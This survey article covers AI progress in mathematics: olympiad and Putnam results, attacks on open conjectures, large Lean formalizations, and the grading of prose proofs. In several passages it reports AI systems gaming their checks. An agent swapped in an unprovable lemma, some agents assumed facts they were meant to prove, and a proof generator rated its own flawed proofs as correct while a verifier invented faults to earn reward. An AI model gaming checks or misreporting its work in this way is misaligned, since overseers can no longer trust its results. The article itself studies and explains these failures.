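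Harmonic's Aristotle solved five problems that year with proofs in Lean. Formal systems tended to need more time. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 reportedly solved five of the 2025 problems in Lean, but Myers (2025) noted that three of them each took longer than the four and a half hours a contestant gets for a whole day's paper. The first problem, in combinatorics, took 16.5 hours.

The December 2025 Putnam competition had twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. Lean checked the proofs from all the systems below, so no human graded them.

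| System | Solved of 12 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 12 | 8 during the exam, 4 in the following days |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | half an hour to 34 hours per problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 9 hours |

AxiomProver came closest to exam conditions. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says that an official proctor sent the company each half of the exam as that session began, and that the system then worked on its own. Its proofs were far longer than a student's. It worked on the third problem for 165 minutes and produced 1,333 lines of Lean with 78 theorems, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

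Numina-Lean-Agent had more help from its developers. Moalla and colleagues report that for the hardest problem, A5, the developers switched to a special workflow with several agents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a $1,000 budget. In h1, GPT-5.2 later solved all twelve problems without the special workflow or the hint, and A5 cost $81.52. That run was not under exam conditions, but Moalla and colleagues think GPT-5.2 was trained too early to have seen the problems.

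Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had earned full marks at the 2026 olympiad, Agence France-Presse reported in July. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. AxiomProver proved all six problems in Lean. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol did too, for about $8 per problem, or $50 in total, though h1 had no time limit and started from formal statements that Axiom had written. Two years earlier, days of computation had not been enough to solve the combinatorics problems.

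### Open problems

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues published the first large test of formal proof search on problems that, unlike contest problems, had no known solution. They ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean, stopping each search after 3,000 unsuccessful sessions. It settled nine, or 2.5%. Experts on the team then checked that each of the nine statements matched the original question.

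Two of the nine come from a question that Erdős and a co-author asked in 1970. They wanted an infinite set of positive integers that isn't too sparse and in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent built such a set from widely separated blocks of numbers.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, and his co-author Adamczewski count the nine statements as seven problems, and they judge that the agent resolved four of those problems unambiguously. The others involved parts of a problem, a variant, or a question whose wording needed interpretation.

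Other success rates are also hard to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that evaluated 700 Erdős conjectures and reported 13 successes. Some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 conjectures were still open.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44, or 9%. Three months later, *OEIS Open* gave the same conjectures to general-purpose models with a few basic tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%) with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Its average cost per solved conjecture was about $10, roughly the same as AlphaProof Nexus's. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200 per conjecture. Solve rates rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

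Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were also obscure and needed only a small change to a known technique, although a few, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous.

He and Adamczewski therefore built a harder test. Bloom picked 68 conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal, and five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

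The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. But 68 attempts at $300 come to about $20,000, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a "few hundred dollars" per Erdős problem, which similarly leaves out most of the search, including the work on the 344 statements their agent failed to settle.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. These brought the total to five conjectures, for more than $220,000 in all.

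| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 |

Repeated attempts helped on a few problems of intermediate difficulty, but for most problems the chance of success per attempt seems close to zero. A pass@k score would average over these very different cases.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest open question Erdős posed. It concerns sets of positive integers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different sums, counting the empty set's sum as 0. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n elements is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this, showing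 that for any fraction, however small, there is such a set whose largest member is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

It isn't clear whether a fixed budget should go into one long attempt or several shorter ones. On five of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, a single attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success. Three attempts by the basic AlphaProof Nexus agent, using the same language model, succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191 per success. h1 failed in all sixteen attempts at a sixth, problem 125. Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open and settled eight, or 3.4%.

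### What forecasters expected

The best-known target was the IMO Grand Challenge, which a group including Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, set in 2019. To meet it, an AI had to win a gold medal by writing Lean proofs in the time allowed to human contestants. The system also had to be open source and available before the contest. The challenge had no deadline, so it was more a goal than a forecast, but forecasters could bet on it.

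In November 2021, two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, each estimated the probability that an AI would be capable of olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano expected fairly smooth AI progress, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. Christiano also estimated the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem on one of the olympiad papers. The table also includes two other predictions. Christian Szegedy, a co-author of the 2022 experiments on autoformalization with Codex, had argued for years that autoformalization would lead to a superhuman AI mathematician. In August 2021, forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind estimated future scores on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers.

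| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano) | 2021 | 8% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Yudkowsky) | 2021 | at least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Hardest olympiad problem by 2025 (Christiano) | 2021 | 4% | Did not happen under his definition |
| Superhuman AI mathematician (Szegedy) | about 2019 | 2029 | Probably too late |
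| Superhuman AI mathematician (Szegedy) | early 2024 | 2026 | Close, depending on the definition |
| Best score on MATH in June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought gold by 2025 unlikely, but AI systems reached it that year. Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result counts in his favour, though a twofold difference on one event is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. The 2025 results did not meet the Grand Challenge's stricter terms, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not write their proofs in Lean and none of the gold-level systems was publicly available before the contest.

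The result in the third row depends on how "the hardest problem" is defined. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five contestants solved. But Christiano had set a rule in advance that picked problem 6 unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it picked problem 3. In 2024 the rule therefore picked problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. In 2025 it picked problem 6, which none of the gold-level systems solved.

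Szegedy's forecast is the hardest to score because "superhuman" has no agreed test. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 supports his revised date of 2026. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to Moalla and colleagues. But at about the same time, GPT-6 Astra failed on 63 of Bloom's 68 conjectures. If "superhuman" means surpassing mathematicians at most of what they do, including choosing questions, then 2026 was too early. His original date of 2029 looks too cautious under most definitions.

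Apart from the contest rule and possibly Szegedy's second date, the errors were all in expecting progress later than it came. People who worked on the problem made the same mistake. In 2024 Gowers said that one of AlphaProof's constructions was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. That same month, Tsoukalas called PutnamBench a hard open challenge, and 25 months later Aleph had solved every problem in it. These are a few well-known predictions, not a representative sample, and several concern the same event.

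## How do people and AI agents formalize large bodies of mathematics?

A large formalization needs thousands of statements, and someone first has to decide what they are, whereas a benchmark gives a prover one finished statement at a time. People record these decisions in a blueprint, an informal account of the whole proof that links each definition and lemma to its Lean version. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao et al., 2026) traces the practice to the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, whose organizers developed the blueprint alongside it.

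Software turns the blueprint into a dependency graph that shows how the results depend on each other and how much of each has been formalized. Suppose a theorem follows from lemmas A and B, and both lemmas use a definition D. Once someone has written D in Lean and stated A and B with `sorry` in place of their proofs, three people can work at the same time. One proves A, one proves B, and one derives the theorem from the two. None of them has to read the others' proofs, because Lean checks each proof against the agreed statement. Volunteers usually claim a lemma in public before starting, so that two people don't prove the same one.

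The Liquid Tensor Experiment worked this way for nineteen months. Johan Commelin's team finished the technical core of Scholze's argument in about the first six months. Language models played no real part in the project.

Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try collaboration on a much larger number of small problems. It concerned laws that an operation ∘ might obey, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x. For each of the 4,694 simplest laws, contributors had to determine which of the others follow from it, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. There were too many for people to claim one by one, so contributors ran automatic provers on them in bulk, used computers to search for counterexamples, and worked on the remaining cases themselves. Lean checked the results, so the organizers could accept proofs from strangers. The project had settled every question in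 Lean by April 2025. Conventional automatic provers did far more of the work than language models, which mostly helped people write supporting software.

### Assistants for human users

Early assistants worked inside the editor. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) made the ReProver model available as a Lean tactic. When a user types `suggest_tactics`, the program tries the model's suggestions on the current goal, hides the ones that cause errors, and shows what each of the others would leave to prove. Another command searches for a complete proof. On proofs from a Lean textbook, this search left an average of 2.08 steps to enter by hand, compared with 3.86 for Aesop, Lean's rule-based search tool. These step counts don't measure how much time a user would save.

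*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) measured how access to AI tools affects people's formalization work. Seven participants each formalized six short proofs, three without AI and three with any tools they liked. Access to tools raised the probability of a correct formalization by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). It had no significant effect on time, but the interval ran from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost, so the study was too small to determine whether the tools save time. The one participant who left most of the work to AI had little experience with Lean and got only one problem right. The study took place before coding agents became common.

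Between March and September 2026, Asher and colleagues built Fuse, an application for supervising such agents. At first, Fuse sent every result through a fixed sequence in which one agent wrote the blueprint entry, others reviewed the entry, stated the result in Lean and proved it, and a person checked the work. By September, an agent called an orchestrator decided what to do next, assigned work to other agents, and ran for hours unattended.

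From May, a team used Fuse for much of a formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The conjecture is that a compact set containing a unit segment in every direction must have dimension three. The team took one difficult estimate as an explicit hypothesis, and a separate group from Nankai University and ByteDance proved that estimate.

The team abandoned Fuse for the last two weeks. One researcher directed a group of agents that added about 592,000 lines in 12 days, of which at most 288,000 were new. Asher and colleagues calculate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months to read a project of this size. They now think that people should read only the definitions, the main statements and the finished release, and that a separately maintained blueprint slows agents down.

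People caught several bad statements, including an unprovable lemma that an agent had substituted for a weaker one it couldn't prove. But the agents in the final two weeks found errors that human reviewers had missed.

Patel and colleagues' tool, Lea, lets a mathematician edit the proof, change the plan or block an action while agents are working. In their case study, a mathematician described a proof about partitions (ways of writing a number as a sum) in ordinary chat messages, and the agents completed it in three sessions. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve a definition or an approach, and made one substantive correction. The study included no comparison with an unsupervised agent, so it is unclear how much the supervision helped.

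### Fermat's Last Theorem

Since 2024, Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formalization, which dozens of copies of its model Claude had written in 11 days. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

The agents followed a 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the proof that Andrew Wiles completed with Taylor's help. In outline, it goes like this:

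1. It is enough to rule out exponent 4 and exponents that are odd primes, because a solution for a multiple of p is also a solution for p. For example, a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵.
2. A solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would give a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as a Frey curve.
3. Wiles and Taylor's work shows that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Ken Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a particularly simple kind. No such form exists, so neither does the solution.

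The argument also needs a result of Barry Mazur's to exclude some exceptional Frey curves. The agents formalized enough of Mazur's work to do this for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier human formalization handled the "regular" odd primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two proofs together cover all odd primes.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating. Anthropic's researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen and others had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes its central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. It serves the purpose of a blueprint, but it consists of Lean statements and grows as the agents work:

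- Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones and look up which unproved statements are ready to work on.
- Statements and proofs are in separate files, so agents can work in parallel and Lean has less to recompile.
- Each statement has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse it.

Peng, who had joined Anthropic, gave occasional instructions about priorities, such as to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The proof is more than 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib.

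In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard describes how he checked the proof. He compiled the code on a machine with 96 processor cores, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He then ran comparator, a program that checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement and looks for forbidden axioms. The proof passed without anyone having to read its 13 million lines. According to Anthropic, the proof's statement matches Mathlib's version of the theorem, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

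In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents, one leading the other 999, finished in 28.7 hours using a shared database and code repository. They wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions these needed and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they would have been from scratch. The shorter proof does show that much of the original 13 million lines was unnecessary.

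### The finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of the 26 sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians published the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

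On 26 October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, starting from a blueprint. The proof has 43.1 million lines, which would take a person almost twelve years to read at 10,000 lines a day. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations.

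Unlike the Fermat project, this one found faults in the literature. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results mathematicians use to show the list is complete.

Cook (2026) defines unbalanced groups in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For any group G, O(G) is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is a group inside another group, and it is normal if the larger group can be "divided" by it to leave another group.) For an element t of G, C(t) is the set of all elements of G that commute with t. G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some t that has no effect when applied twice.

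The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form an unbalanced group. Let t swap the first two cards. The rearrangements that commute with t are the twelve that keep the first two cards in the first two positions. Among these, the three rotations of the last three cards (counting the one that moves nothing) form a normal subgroup, so O(C(t)) has three elements. But the full group's only normal subgroup of odd size contains just the rearrangement that moves nothing.

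The theorem classifies the groups for which this happens. Its 1986 proof was wrong because it relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom's team proved the theorem by a different route, so the classification stands, although one of the published proofs supporting it was unsound for forty years. The team's accompanying paper covers the new proof, not the whole formalization.

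### Papers formalized by their authors

Individual mathematicians can now formalize their own work. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Scott Armstrong, who studies differential equations in Paris, lists what he and his collaborators formalized in two to three weeks.

| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
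| Two further regularity theorems on fluid flow | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on the limits of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
| Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher on homogenization | not stated | 381,000 |

Armstrong gives the sources to an orchestrator, which plans the proof as a dependency graph. The orchestrator also writes the main statements in Lean and freezes them so that no other agent can change them. Up to twelve agents then fill in the proofs. Most of them run on a cheap model that gets about 80% of the work right, and stronger models repair the rest. Liehr and colleagues offer a basic set of prompts that they say can formalize any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib.

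In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process on 20 papers about mathematical optimization. Their system extracts every definition, lemma and theorem from a paper, arranges them in layers by dependency and finishes one layer before starting the next. All 20 projects compiled without `sorry`. Four experts then compared the 494 statements with the papers and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 were in seven papers, and the researchers corrected them before releasing the code. In some cases, an agent had assumed a key fact it was supposed to prove.

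The corrected code has 110,910 lines for 411 pages, about 270 lines per page. Armstrong and Vicol's paper took almost 1,900 lines per page. Part of the difference may be because Bai and colleagues first built a shared library of background results from a textbook. But the subjects also differ, and the optimization system has an agent that shortens finished proofs, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how many lines a good library saves.

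### What it costs

| Project | Time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzard's Fermat project | five years | £1 million |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | 11 days | about 6 billion output tokens |
| Anthropic's second run | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion output tokens |
| Paper2Lean, 20 papers | not stated | about 2.2 billion tokens |
| Armstrong's papers | 1–2 days each where stated | several $200 subscriptions |

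Anthropic has not said how much its proof cost, and Buzzard wonders whether it was more than his grant. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million output tokens, according to Asher and colleagues, so 6 billion would cost $150,000. The actual cost could be several times higher, because Anthropic used a stronger model and this estimate excludes the text the agents read, the failed experiments and the staff.

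The £1 million also pays for work that Anthropic did not attempt. Buzzard promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive guide to the modern proof. Anthropic went further on the proof itself, since Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

AI models can prove routine lemmas cheaply. Asher and colleagues gave seven models one attempt each at 52 lemmas, and every model proved at least 45. Including failed attempts, the cost per proved lemma ranged from 4 to 53 cents across the models. The cheapest model that proved all 52 cost 8 cents per lemma, so expensive models are better used for planning the work than for proving easy lemmas.

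### Is the code any use?

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Their main example is a human project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete the proof before the team did. The team continued with the eight-dimensional case and tried to clean up the company's code. This was more trouble than starting again, so they threw the code away and rewrote it, still with a lot of help from AI.

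Nobody seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorems or Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirming them added almost nothing. Avigad and colleagues think the value of formalizing a known result lies in definitions and lemmas that others can build on, and in the better ideas people have while organizing them. They think Anthropic's 13 million lines probably have little lasting value, and they fear that poor formalizations will do harm by using up money and discouraging people from doing the work properly. They make an exception for new results such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where the written argument was hard to follow and the Lean check added real information about whether it was correct.

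The classification of finite simple groups is the best counterexample to the claim that checking accepted theorems is pointless. Ten days after the criticism appeared, Axiom announced that a proof on which the classification depended was wrong. That discovery is valuable even if nobody ever imports the code, but it doesn't address the complaint about reuse.

Formalization can also speed up refereeing, even when the code is inelegant. Buzzard, though he co-wrote the criticism, expects it to make reviewing far less painful and to expose papers that rest on results merely "known to the experts". A referee would still have to read the statements, but this is much less work than checking every proof. The Paper2Lean audit covered 494 statements in 20 papers, or about 25 per paper, and roughly one in 24 was wrong before correction.

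Some groups are now trying to have agents write reusable code. On 4 November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry, with each Lean result linked to the original text. A library's size does not guarantee its quality, however. Lean users found fatal errors in the Meta textbook library, which Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of agents to build in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*.

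Tau Ceti, a library that Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative support, puts more weight on review. People write the review rules and the roadmaps of what to formalize, and AI agents write and review all the code. The reviewing agents look for empty statements, duplicated work and definitions that are too narrow to reuse. A normal contribution can add at most 3,000 lines, and contributors pay for their own agents. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but doesn't send its code there, and it leaves it to human-curated libraries to make the mathematics clear.

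TauCeti's success depends on whether other projects build on it. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine packages that do. At least two of them belong to Lean's developers, so there is little evidence yet of use by outsiders.

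## Is formal proof still needed when models reason well in ordinary language?

The formalizations of 2026 ran to millions of lines of Lean that few people will ever read. General models can now also write good proofs in ordinary language, and other models can check them for mistakes. If that checking were reliable enough, most mathematicians might not need formal proof.

### The case for prose

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad without writing any Lean. A general-purpose OpenAI model later disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Avigad and colleagues criticize much of what AI companies have published, but they say this result was done well and that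 other mathematicians have built on it.

Prose is also far shorter than Lean code, and it can use any concept its readers know, whether or not Mathlib defines it.

Models have become good at finding mistakes in proofs written in prose too. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

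A person can confirm a reported mistake by checking the step in question, but confirming a report that a proof has no mistakes requires rechecking every step.

### How a model learns to grade proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that both writes proofs in prose and grades them. They trained it in stages:

1. Experts scored model-written proofs of contest problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
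2. A model called the verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then score it. The closer its score was to the experts' score, the higher its reward.
3. The verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a fault, provided the score was right. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Its rating became part of the verifier's reward.
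4. A third model, the generator, learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward.

The generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it grade each of its proofs and used this reward:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of the generator's self-assessment. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

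| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for reporting that its proof is flawed than for calling the flawed proof correct. On hard problems, the final model writes 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times and revises the best. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

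### How often is the grader wrong?

Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier approves a wrong proof. They report that the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 once its reward included the meta-verifier's rating, but the meta-verifier also produced those quality scores. Human experts provided stronger evidence by marking the model's best proofs for 24 contest problems. They judged 20 problems fully solved, and the proofs of those 20 had passed all 64 checks. Even if no wrong proof passed, a sample of 20 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%.

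Repeated checks help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. But if the model never detects that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one. In the contest runs, the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so it probably missed the same kinds of flaws in both roles. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) left one model out of its tests because of earlier evidence of bias towards a model's own work.

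Common measures of agreement can also make a grader look more reliable than it is. One measure in that study weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, giving 7 to a proof worth 6 counts only 1/49 as much as giving 7 to a proof worth 0. That weighting is reasonable for a contest, but in research, a theorem may be false even if its proof has only a small gap.

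Training adds another risk. The score s in the reward formula comes from the verifier, so a wrong proof that the verifier scores as correct gets the same 1.00 as a right one. The generator can then learn to write proofs that score well whether or not they are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple version of this problem. A model has to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the reward depends only on the last replacement. Answers that get only that replacement right receive the same reward as fully correct answers.

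Shao and colleagues respond by retraining the verifier as the generator improves. For each new proof, they collect many analyses and have the meta-verifier check any reported faults. The proof gets a low label if faults are confirmed and a 1 if no analysis finds a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. The researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the wrong proof gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained to approve similar proofs.

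The grading rules also forbid a proof from using a published result without proving it. This stops the generator from covering a gap with a citation, but almost every research paper would break the same rule. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether a research-level proof is correct without expert review. Its model attempted ten research problems, and experts thought at least five of the proofs were probably right. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, another proof that first seemed correct turned out to be wrong.

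### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

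Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By Xena's estimate, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though in some the code states a different result from the paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

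The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

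The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for the value of Lean. The three papers shared one error, and more than half of the release had no Lean code, so the error could easily have occurred in that part by chance. A better argument is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step before two other papers depended on it.

Human referees can't check the papers as fast as the model writes them. If each manuscript took one expert a month, the release would need 60 years of expert time. Many of the papers are long, and some depend on each other. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions) is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the release. A referee would have to check those too.

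Refereeing can be slow even for a single human proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to repair it, and it grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check was complete in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Lean can greatly reduce how much a mathematician must read to check a theorem. A 199-page paper in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result in November.) Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A mathematician can find out whether the theorem is true by reading those nine lines and running the checker.

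### Prose first, Lean afterwards

Mathematicians can use prose and Lean together. A model can search for a proof in prose, where it has the most training material and needs no formal library, and then translate the result into Lean. OpenAI did this for ten problems in the summer of 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then worked with the model to write the manuscripts, after which the model formalized each argument.

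The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is the clearest example. A wave can focus very sharply at one instant, and the conjecture limits how sharply it can stay focused over a period of time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, roughly because waves can travel along thin tubes. If tubes pointing in every direction could fit into very little space, waves sent along them would pile up more than local smoothing allows.

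OpenAI's models found a proof of local smoothing on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. If formalization takes a day, there is little reason to publish first and check later, as OpenAI had done with much of the release three weeks earlier. The Lean check could not help people understand the new results. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups for that purpose.

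The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has had both kinds of scrutiny. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in 2009, and the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with AI in November 2026. It concerns how much of its input a quantum computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question:

1. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T.
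2. The conjecture says that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, at least one input bit has a substantial influence on its value.
3. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial and look for the next influential bit. For most inputs, the polynomial soon becomes nearly constant, and the computer knows the answer.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than a classical computer. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson writes that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. The certificate protects against a mistake the experts missed, while understanding the proof lets them explain the argument and use it elsewhere.

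### What formal proof adds

Mathematicians use proofs to establish that a theorem is true and to understand why. AI developers also use them to train models. Formal proof helps with these three uses to different degrees.

Formal proof is most useful for establishing that a theorem is true. A grader's approval is evidence of unknown strength, but once a proof passes Lean's check, errors can remain only in the formal statement, its definitions or the checker. This matters most when the prose is too long or too obscure for experts to judge, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For a two-page contest solution, a competent reader is usually enough.

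A Lean certificate adds little to understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says that the Lean proof of a result in his field gave him no understanding. The prose version didn't help much either, because it explained routine preparations at length and introduced the key idea deep in the paper without comment.

Formalization can help people understand a proof when they work with its code. Lee gives an example from the project Tao led in 2023, which formalized a bound of 2K¹². When someone later found that the exponent could be lowered to 11, the existing code made it fairly easy to formalize the improvement. A mathematician can change a number in a formal proof and see which steps fail.

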